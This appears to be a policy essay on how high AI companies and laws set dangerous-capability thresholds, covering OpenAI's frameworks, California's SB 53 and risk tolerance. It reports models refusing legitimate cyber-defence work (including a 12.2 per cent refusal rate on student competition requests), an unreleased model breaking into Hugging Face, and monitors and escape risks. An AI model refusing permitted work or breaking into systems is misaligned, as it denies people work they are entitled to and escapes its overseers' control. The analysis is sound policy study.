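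Even in cybersecurity, a company that can tell defenders from attackers doesn't need a high threshold to help defenders. OpenAI tries to tell them apart by vetting users. Its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes several tiers of access, with a more permissive model for approved users. OpenAI still blocks those users from activities such as deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. If vetting were quick and reliable, OpenAI could set a low threshold and still give defenders most of what they need. Whether it is quick and reliable is another empirical question, and many defenders say it isn't.

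### The cost of false alarms

The best measurement of over-refusal comes from a student competition. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague answers as refusals, and they refused most often on some of the most important tasks:

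| Type of request | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as requests without them. They refused students who explained that they had permission 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for other students. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

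But the complaints have continued with newer models. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, and it refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, delayed their response. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the case to argue that every refusal delays defenders, while attackers simply choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Most organizations could not do the same. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models, similarly concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that closed models had failed the defenders because of their guardrails, while an open one had helped.

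In November 2026 a developer had a smaller version of the same problem when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product (./techtipsy, *Fuck your AI safeguards*, 2026). It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several business days, showing identification, and giving up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept his data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, so this was a false alarm by the company's own rules. Cornelißen also cautions that this is one person's experience, though the post drew a lot of sympathy from other programmers.

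The developer finished the job with another GLM model. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, told a similar story, and he thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are making the same move. When legitimate users leave, the original model's developer loses their business and can no longer monitor what they do. Strict safeguards can then fail at both of their purposes, since attackers leave too.

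OpenAI expected some of these drawbacks from Astra's safeguards, warning that they might interrupt long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. The monitor stops tasks outright if they run through the interface that other companies build on. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. It did not report what share of legitimate requests Astra refused, so nobody outside the company can weigh the added protection against the legitimate work lost.

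Some false alarms are unavoidable because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that a million security requests include 100 from people planning serious attacks, and that a filter stops 90 of those along with 5 per cent of the rest. It will block about 50,000 legitimate requests, more than 550 for every dangerous one it stops. That is too many if each attack would have cost a few thousand dollars, but probably acceptable if one of them would have shut down a national power grid. This may be the best argument for a high bar, because it explains why a filter can be worth having against a catastrophe but a mistake against ordinary crime.

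But a high threshold doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. The models in the student competition came out well before February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. In these cases, the models refused because of ordinary safety training and filters, which companies apply regardless of the threshold. The evidence on false alarms mainly counts against clumsy filters and slow exemptions. It counts against a low threshold only if crossing that threshold leads to more of them.

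### Whether ordinary policies catch the smaller harms

A high bar is much easier to defend if something else deals with the harms that fall below it. OpenAI relies on its usage policies, monitoring and investigations for this, and Google DeepMind relies on its wider safety practices. Whether these measures work is an empirical question, and at least one case suggests they can fail badly.

In June 2026, Uren described an investigation by the security firm OALABS into a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled, and left his own résumé on a computer he used for the attacks. In more than a thousand sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but these flags didn't stop him. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, before OpenAI had treated any model as High in cybersecurity. The damage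 from the break-ins was presumably far below hundreds of billions of dollars, so this was the kind of harm that OpenAI leaves to its ordinary policies.

It is only one case, and it came to light because the hacker was careless. Nobody can tell from it how many other attackers the policies stopped. Uren doesn't blame the safeguards much, because he thinks it is impossible to distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. If he is right, that is a problem for the high-bar position as well as for its critics, because ordinary usage policies also depend on this distinction.

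For persuasion, "handled elsewhere" partly means that people outside OpenAI have to handle it. OpenAI has its own rules and investigations, but it says that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It supports some of that work, such as technical standards and state laws on labeling the origin of AI content, but a company can't promise that such efforts will succeed.

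Google DeepMind's rules are also quite permissive below the bar. If a model reaches none of its levels in a domain, the company deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. In cybersecurity, the company tracks no lower level, so this conclusion depends entirely on whether it set the critical level correctly.

### Whether companies notice in time

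A high threshold also leaves less room for delay. If a company finds out late that a model has crossed a low threshold, the model may still be some distance from causing a disaster, but there is no such margin when the threshold itself describes a disaster.

Models can improve quickly between tests. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI sensibly said in December that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model might be High, two months before it first treated a model as High. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, and says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is reducing its safety margin. It may also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far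 from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

OpenAI identified Astra's capabilities before release, but a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Tests can detect a capability only once the model has it. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra after a few days of new results, and the model may have been close to Critical for some time before the stricter controls began. To avoid that, a company with a high threshold needs an earlier trigger for preparing the safeguards, and it must set that trigger before knowing how much the next model will improve.

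## The case that the levels are set too high

Critics said the levels were too high almost as soon as OpenAI published them, though most of these critics liked the framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that it had exceeded his expectations. He was happy that he and OpenAI could now "talk price", meaning that they agreed on the kind of rule, but they differed a lot over how strict it should be. He thought the Critical thresholds in particular were too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same month, began as praise. A day later the writer mostly took the praise back, worried that an AI system "could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical" in any category. SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk, told OpenAI in *A brief assessment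 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework's ceilings were "often substantially too high".

These verdicts cover model autonomy as well as misuse. In the 2023 framework, autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research alone, and its levels alarmed Mowshowitz most. He thought the cyber thresholds were "in a relatively good state". He called the thresholds for biological and similar weapons "a bit of a mess", but not obviously too high or too low. His specific arguments are therefore a better guide than his overall verdict to what might be wrong with the misuse levels.

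### High and Critical are close together

Mowshowitz noticed that a model that met both of the 2023 criteria for High in cybersecurity would be "almost all the way to Critical". He reasoned that Critical was clearly not too low, so if High was that close to it, High was probably too high.

Two thresholds can be close together and both correct if the danger rises steeply between them. The main problem with closeness is that it can leave a company too little time to prepare. Reaching High is supposed to warn the company that it may soon need the much stronger safeguards that Critical requires, but that warning is of little use if the next training run takes the model to Critical.

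Mowshowitz wrote that the High and Critical levels often seemed close "in time or ability". People can debate the gap in ability from the definitions, but a claim about the gap in time is a prediction about how fast models will improve. Cybersecurity has provided a first test of that prediction, since OpenAI began treating a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical by September.

Stein-Perlman thought the Critical level for cyber sounded "extremely high" and the High level sounded "pretty vague". If he is right that High is vague, nobody can say exactly how far below Critical it is.

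In biology, Mowshowitz doubted that helping someone who had taken one introductory course make a known weapon (High in 2023) really differed from helping anyone do so (Critical). He bet that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. He also saw little difference between helping an expert create a new threat and helping an expert create a highly dangerous one. He concluded that the two capabilities in each pair belonged at the same level.

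OpenAI's 2025 rewrite removed both distinctions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz said that the biological definitions now made more sense, and added "Sold!" He also described these thresholds as "strengthened", which is odd, because OpenAI now rated a model that lets anyone make a known weapon as High instead of Critical. The new definitions are clearer but not stricter, so a critic who mainly wanted the levels to trigger sooner should have been less pleased.

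OpenAI's best answer to the argument that the levels are too close together is that it starts work on safeguards early. Its 2025 framework says this work will begin when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before any formal decision. That helps if the company can predict when a model will reach the next level. But a company would also need to start early if the levels were too close together, so the policy gives the argument some support.

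The argument that the levels are too high is strongest outside misuse. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Mowshowitz predicted that there wouldn't be much time between High and Critical for AI self-improvement. High in this category is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a good research engineer as an assistant. A model at that level would help build its successor, which would bring Critical closer. Skill at hacking doesn't speed up AI research in the same way, although general progress in coding may produce both hacking and research skills.

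### Models just below High

In Mowshowitz's thought experiment, GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, could find possible security flaws, help turn known flaws into attacks, or both. Many people with ordinary skill in the field would become able to carry out high-value exploits they could not have managed before, although the model would need their help repeatedly. Defenders could use it too. Mowshowitz asked whether it would be responsible to release this model.

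Under the 2023 wording, the model would fall short of High because it could not produce exploits "without human intervention". Mowshowitz thought it wasn't obvious whether releasing it would be wrong, but that the situation called for caution at the very least. If the improvement was large, he wouldn't want attackers to get the model at the same time as defenders of key systems.

A model can increase how much harm people can do without doing much by itself. Suppose a thousand people can carry out a certain kind of attack, and a new model raises this to fifty thousand, all of whom still have to work alongside it. There are now fifty times as many potential attackers, even though the model has automated nothing. Stein-Perlman made the same objection to the 2025 wording, whose examples are about automation. He wrote that AI might "massively boost humans" before it reaches that point, and "that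 would be scary". OpenAI could reply that a shortage of skilled people is itself a bottleneck, so a model that removed it would be High, a reading the wording allows but doesn't require.

The biological threshold is similarly unclear about how many people a model must help. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether a High model had to enable 0.01 per cent of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between a hundred new potential weapon makers and a million. The threshold might therefore be far too high or quite low, depending on who applies it.

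In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether each demands, requests, encourages or allows something. They concluded that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. Their example was o1, which OpenAI released after rating it Medium for biological and chemical threats and for persuasion.

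The evidence for "encourages" is OpenAI's removal of the labels Low and Medium, which is weak encouragement at most. Medium models also probably could not contribute much to severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. But Coggins and colleagues are right that the framework requires no additional safeguards below High, however close to High a model is.

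Mowshowitz mostly agreed that a model that exactly reaches Medium is fine to release, but he "definitely" did not agree that every model that falls short of High in internal tests is. He liked to score models on a continuous scale, with Medium at 2 and High at 3, and he put GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 in cybersecurity. A model at 2.9 would be much more dangerous, but the same rules would apply to it. When OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, he was sorry to lose a scale that had helped him describe such differences.

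SaferAI argued that a model just below several thresholds at once could be more dangerous than one that is over a single threshold and weak everywhere else. A company could produce such a model unintentionally if it responded to a failed test by going back to an earlier stage of training and making just enough changes to pass. OpenAI has since recognized one dangerous combination, High cyber capability in a model that can also act alone for long periods.

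Stein-Perlman gave a good reply to some of this. He considered biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" when a developer provides a model over the internet and can withdraw it, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale. This is more plausible for hacking than for biology, where the first successful misuse could start an epidemic. It also depends on somebody noticing. Nobody stopped the hacker Uren described in time, and he resembles the people in Mowshowitz's thought experiment. But he was one careless man, and Mowshowitz imagined a large number of new attackers. It is hard to measure whether models below High cause a lot of harm, because the harm would be spread over many small incidents that victims often don't report.

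### Stopping at Critical is too late

Mowshowitz pointed out that if a company trains a model until it reaches Critical and then stops, "you are by definition creating a critical-risk-level AI". Someone could steal the model, or it could do damage during training or testing. He wanted companies to halt when further development could plausibly take a model over the threshold. If they crossed it by accident, he wanted them to go back to an earlier version and consider deleting the new one.

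In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that if it forecast that a model would reach Critical, it would have enough protections in place by the time the model got there. Mowshowitz praised the references to forecasting but objected strongly to the idea that protections could bring a Critical model back down to High. He argued that training itself might be dangerous, so protections should count only if they work continuously and the model is never at Critical without them.

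A rule that takes effect only after a test detects an ability can't prevent a model from developing it. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to test at every doubling of effective computing power during training, so a model could also cross the threshold between tests.

Whether a Critical model is dangerous just by existing inside a laboratory is a separate, factual question, and the answer probably differs by domain. Mowshowitz could imagine a model with Critical knowledge of biological weapons that was safe as long as nobody provoked it. He found this much harder to imagine for hacking, where the model may be able to attack the systems meant to contain it.

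His rule could also become a general pause on frontier development, because if forecasts are poor, almost any large training run "could plausibly" reach Critical. Some people would welcome a pause, but it is a much bigger demand than moving a threshold. To make the rule more precise, SaferAI suggested that researchers study how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger, and use the pattern to predict when a planned model would cross a threshold. It acknowledged that this still needed research.

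OpenAI's 2025 framework takes a middle course by requiring additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or "are forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had any such model. When Mowshowitz read the framework, he repeated his warning that pauses had to come before Critical, and he wasn't confident that Critical was far away.

Events in August 2026 supported the logical part of his argument. OpenAI had already built Astra and was using it internally when it concluded that the model might be Critical, and it had to pause the work that did not meet its new security requirements. A different model, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, had already broken into Hugging Face. That suggests that a model can do real damage during development before its developer rates it Critical, although the damage in this case was far below the scale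 of severe harm. A few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI cited both it and Astra as signs of "growing risks".

The clearest example of a threshold that comes too late is again in AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical by becoming a "superhuman" research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three new generations would have arrived before OpenAI could confirm that a model met the second condition. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would come first. (Six months at five times the normal speed is two and a half years' worth, which still supports the argument.) The cyber and biological thresholds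 avoid this defect because they describe what a model can do, not what has already happened as a result.

### Testers find less than the public does

Mowshowitz wrote that no small team, however skilled, can bring out everything a model can do "the same way the internet inevitably will after deployment". Users will try things that testers did not think of. SaferAI expected that within a year of a model's release, people would have better ways to prompt it, fine-tune it and connect it to other software than anything the evaluators had tried.

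If tests understate what a model can do, a company that wants to act at a certain level of danger has to act at a lower test score. Suppose a score of 70 indicates the threshold, and evaluators think better techniques could add up to 15 points. They should then treat any model that scores 55 or more as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's first policy had such a "safety buffer", and the 2023 post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had no real equivalent. The post added that where a company sets its thresholds is what matters, not whether it says it has a buffer. A company with a low threshold and no buffer can be just as cautious as one with a high threshold and a large buffer.

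In 2025 Stein-Perlman still found no buffer. He argued that it was not enough for OpenAI to treat its results as a lower bound, because "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". An evaluator can get an upper bound by adding to its results a cautious estimate of what better testing would find. OpenAI had sometimes rushed its tests to avoid delaying a release, and he thought a large enough buffer would let it safely finish some of them after the release.

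OpenAI's framework says that the company incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but not how. OpenAI has since become more cautious in practice. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, which OpenAI published with the model of that name in February 2026, said that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz credited the company for this: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." But he complained that OpenAI didn't apply the same rule to the model's ability to act alone for long periods, where it also couldn't rule out a High rating.

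The "cannot rule out" standard provides much of the protection that a buffer would, but it covers only the doubts testers have at the time of testing. If they are confident, and correct, that a model is below High with today's tools, the standard makes no allowance for next year's tools. However, OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations when necessary.

This is the easiest of the criticisms to test. Evaluators could take a model that a company rated below High and repeat the same tests a year later, using the best methods users had developed by then. The difference in scores would show roughly how large the buffer should have been. If the difference was small, companies could drop the buffer and avoid some of the false alarms it causes.

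### Dangers that nobody has listed

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can name and measure, which in effect makes the threshold for any other danger infinitely high. Mowshowitz argued that defending only against "moves I can lay out in detail" is bound to fail, especially against a model that may be smarter than the people listing the moves. He was mainly concerned about AI systems acting on their own, but human attackers can also think of things that OpenAI hasn't.

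The 2023 framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI removed in 2025. Mowshowitz complained that the new plan was to revise the framework after such dangers became known. Stein-Perlman wrote that removing the process was "good" because it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". Mowshowitz also wanted to keep persuasion in the framework, but Stein-Perlman was content to see it removed.

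Coggins and colleagues tried to measure how much the list leaves out by comparing it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI gave priority to evaluating risks in only three. The other 21 include serious problems, such as unfair discrimination and environmental damage, that nobody would expect a framework about sudden mass casualties to cover. Their examples of omissions within the covered categories are more relevant. The framework doesn't call for evaluations of whether a model can help develop powerful explosives or lethal autonomous weapons.

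OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the rewrite, described the narrower list as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company also keeps a list of research topics that it may later promote to full categories. A practical reason for leaving unknown dangers off the narrower list is that nobody can write a High threshold for them or say which safeguards it should trigger.

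In 2023, Mowshowitz suggested adding a category based on a model's general intelligence, raw capability and economic value, since a very capable model is more likely to be dangerous in ways nobody has foreseen. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the framework on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called for levels based on general intelligence. Such a threshold couldn't specify a particular filter, but it could require a slower release or closer monitoring. For risks that OpenAI can name but not yet measure, Mowshowitz proposed that it use its judgment and treat any suspected High capability as High.

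A single catastrophe of a kind that no framework had listed would confirm this argument, but several years without one would hardly refute it, because one could still happen later.

### What the critics got from the 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's change to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the one that most resembles something a critic had asked for. In 2023 Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to replace "all software projects" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" them. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is at least as easy to satisfy, though it is unknown whether his post influenced the change. He had also wanted to insert "many" before "hardened targets" in the criterion about planning attacks. OpenAI left that criterion alone, which was probably the better choice. Mowshowitz had read it as referring to all hardened targets, but it doesn't say "all",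 and on a more natural reading his edit would have made the threshold harder to reach.

He nevertheless judged the new cyber levels "essentially unchanged", and still worried that High was too high and that models would pass quickly from High to Critical. That understates the change if OpenAI would have applied "all" literally; otherwise, the new wording only made its existing practice explicit. He may also have cared more about High, where his thought experiment still had no clear answer.

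By then Mowshowitz's larger disagreement with OpenAI was about whether the safeguards would work. He doubted that ordinary protections such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks would be enough for High models, let alone Critical ones. He thought they would probably provide only "mitigation and time" against biological and chemical misuse. If he is right, a lower threshold would bring in those protections earlier without making them adequate, and a company would still have to decide how much risk to accept when it released the model. SaferAI wanted OpenAI to address that question directly by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be at each level, which it thought would also be the best way to settle disagreements about where the ceilings belong.

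## The case for setting levels from tolerable risk, and in law

Defenders and critics of high thresholds mostly argue about what a model can do and how much that helps an attacker. A third view is that a threshold is too high if a model just below it poses more risk than people should accept, so nobody can judge a threshold without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Two experts could agree on how useful a model is to hackers and still disagree about whether OpenAI's High threshold is too high, because one would accept a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and the other only 0.1 per cent.

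Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, developed this view at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. They contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state how much risk would be too much. In one of their examples, an AI system could raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of economic damage, X, by at most Y percentage points. They do not give values for X and Y.

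Other industries have set their own risk thresholds. An OECD article about discussions at the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. That rule specifies both how severe the event is and how likely it may be, so an engineer can use it to work out how reliable each part has to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as a proxy for risk.

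Taken literally, the third view is a little too strong. Even without deciding how much risk to accept, people can see that "all software projects", in OpenAI's 2023 cyber level, was a nearly impossible standard. And if two thresholds imposed the same burden, the lower one would be better whatever risk people accepted. But most of the remaining disagreements are about whether extra protection is worth the burden, and the view seems right about those.

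### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. An example with invented numbers shows how a risk threshold could help set a capability threshold.

Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. If analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try such an attack with the model's help, the model can raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 10,000 before it reaches the limit. Specialists then describe what a model would need to be able to do to help that much, and that description becomes the capability threshold. The developer needs safeguards for any model above the threshold.

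If the available safeguards would stop nine groups out of ten, the model could raise the chance of success for a group that gets through by about 1 in 1,000 without exceeding the tolerable risk. Describing a model that gives this much help would set a second, higher threshold, above which those safeguards are no longer enough. If the government accepted ten times as much risk, both thresholds would allow ten times as much help. OpenAI could have derived High and Critical from a calculation like this, but its framework doesn't contain one.

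The calculation also needs a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that developers measure marginal risk from different baselines, so their results aren't comparable. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If it moved with each new model, ten models in a row could each add a 1 in 1,000 chance without breaking the rule.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. An evaluator can check whether a model completes a task, but no experiment can show directly that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack has gone up by 1 in 1,000. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve.

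*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives similar advice. It warns that modeling every possible risk scenario is extremely difficult, and recommends starting with a few. It also sets the useful standard that, for any threshold, several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same answer about the same model. Risk estimates would often fail that test today, but OpenAI's High level in biology might fail it too, because it is unclear what share of novices a model must help.

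The companies accept the general principle. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as a way to keep risks "within acceptable levels", but few companies have said what those levels are. SaferAI asked OpenAI to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be at each of its risk levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored OpenAI 0 per cent on whether it stated its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, because its framework gave no probability for any specific risk.

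OpenAI has since moved some way toward this approach. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to comply with the law, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattack, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It doesn't say what probability it would accept, so an outsider can't check whether a model stayed within the limit.

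### How large a disaster has to be

Most frameworks and laws contain only half of a risk threshold. They define the smallest disaster that counts as severe or catastrophic, but they set no limit on how likely such a disaster can be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Its floor is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:

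| Document | People | Money | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | A "foreseeable and material risk" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | "foreseeable and material risks" |

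If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the floor in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 40 times California's for the number of people harmed. For financial harm, it is at least 200 times California's. In its compliance document, OpenAI adopts a floor close to California's, though its example counts only deaths and the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI explains there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it isn't tied to legal requirements.

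The number 50 has no special scientific basis. According to analyses prepared for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the floor at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and by September 2025 it was more than 50. The $1 billion figure stayed the same. Legislators were presumably choosing which disasters the state should worry about, not responding to a discovery about AI. OpenAI made the same kind of choice when it wrote "thousands".

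A low floor doesn't by itself make a law broad. Under SB 53 the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
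- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a large gap because it seems to exclude any cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, however much damage the attack does. The hacker Uren described was directing his models, so his attacks might not have qualified even if they had done billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's High level requires much more harm but could cover help to a human attacker. Persuasion isn't on California's list, although a model that swindled people without supervision might be committing "theft by false pretense".

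SB 53 also sets a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same answer. In this respect, the law's baseline resembles OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described it as narrower than California's law in one way: it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That wording could matter more than the number of deaths, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe may well be foreseeable and material without making the catastrophe probable.

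Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). This is close to what Koessler and colleagues want, except that each company chooses its own threshold. In its compliance document, OpenAI relies mainly on its three capability tiers. It calls the cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds", but they measure what a model can do and don't state how much risk is acceptable, which the code requires.

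### Two imaginary models

The choice of floor can change which model looks more dangerous. The following figures are invented.

Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, which averages 10 deaths a year. Model B enables ten attacks a year that kill 60 people each, or 600 deaths. If a company judges each attack separately, a floor of 50 deaths covers both models, but a floor in the thousands covers only Model A, even though Model B's expected death toll is 60 times higher.

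OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't limited to a single incident, so the company could add Model B's attacks together. After four years they would have killed 2,400 people, which is severe by any reading of "thousands". California's single-incident rule makes the result depend just as much on how the deaths are divided among attacks. If Model B caused the same 600 deaths in sixty attacks that killed ten people each, it would fall below California's floor too.

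There are still reasons to worry more about Model A than the averages suggest. Model B's attacks would begin almost immediately, and the developer could withdraw it after the first few. Model A might show no sign of danger for years and then be used to kill 10,000 people in one event. A disaster of that size can also overwhelm hospitals and governments, which makes each death harder to prevent. Someone who gives these points enough weight could reasonably assign the first specialist team to Model A.

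But they don't justify ignoring Model B. A safeguard that halved either model's risk would save an average of 5 lives a year with Model A and 300 with Model B. A company that wants its strictest procedures to cover only enormous disasters can have a second, lighter set for a model like B. A low threshold is easier to justify when meeting it requires less of the developer. California's law partly works this way. It mostly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on risks and incidents, which costs much less than halting development.

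OpenAI's two floors could be defended on the same grounds, with the higher one triggering stricter action. However, its compliance document also rules out deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk, and the risks that document covers include incidents with just over 50 deaths. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. So OpenAI has already accepted, on paper, that disasters far too small for its Preparedness Framework can block a release.

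### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Airlines fly millions of times a year, and engineers can test a part until it fails. There is no comparable record of AI-enabled attacks that killed thousands of people, and attackers adapt when defenses change. The OECD article warns against the comparison with aviation and nuclear power ("beware the analogy"), and people at the summit discussion stressed how hard it would be to set similar thresholds for AI.

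One reply is that a capability threshold depends on the same guess, but leaves it unstated. When a company decides that it can release a model without extra safeguards because the model can't quite help a novice make a weapon, it assumes that the chance of disaster below that point is small enough. Writing the assumption down as a number lets other people dispute it, though it doesn't make the assumption more accurate. Critics could then argue, for example, that the company has assumed ten dangerous groups when there are a hundred.

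A rough estimate can also be good enough. Model A's yearly chance of enabling its attack would have to be 60 times as high, at 6 per cent, for its expected deaths to match Model B's, so an analyst who was wrong by a factor of ten would still rank the two correctly. If experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, that is also worth knowing, and a cautious company could act on the higher estimates.

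This reply works better for comparing dangers than for setting a threshold. The earlier example assumed ten groups. With a hundred, the limit on how much a model could help each group would be a tenth as high. So even if a government could agree on a tolerable risk, the capability threshold based on it might be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

A company that wants to launch a model can also understate its risk by choosing a lower probability at each step of the calculation. If five probabilities are multiplied together and each is half what it should be, the final estimate is 32 times too low. A failed capability test is harder to explain away. It therefore seems sensible to use capability thresholds to make the decision, as Koessler and colleagues advise, and to publish the risk estimate behind them so that outsiders can challenge it.

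### Who should choose

Deciding how many deaths to risk for a technology's benefits is partly a moral and political choice. Engineers have no special authority to make it, and the people who would die in an attack mostly have no say in a company's launch decisions. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds.

Regulators haven't worked out how to set these levels. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at institutions including the OECD, found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and requires them to describe how they define and assess those thresholds. From 2027, a state department will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier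 model and a frontier developer, but this review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the harm floor.

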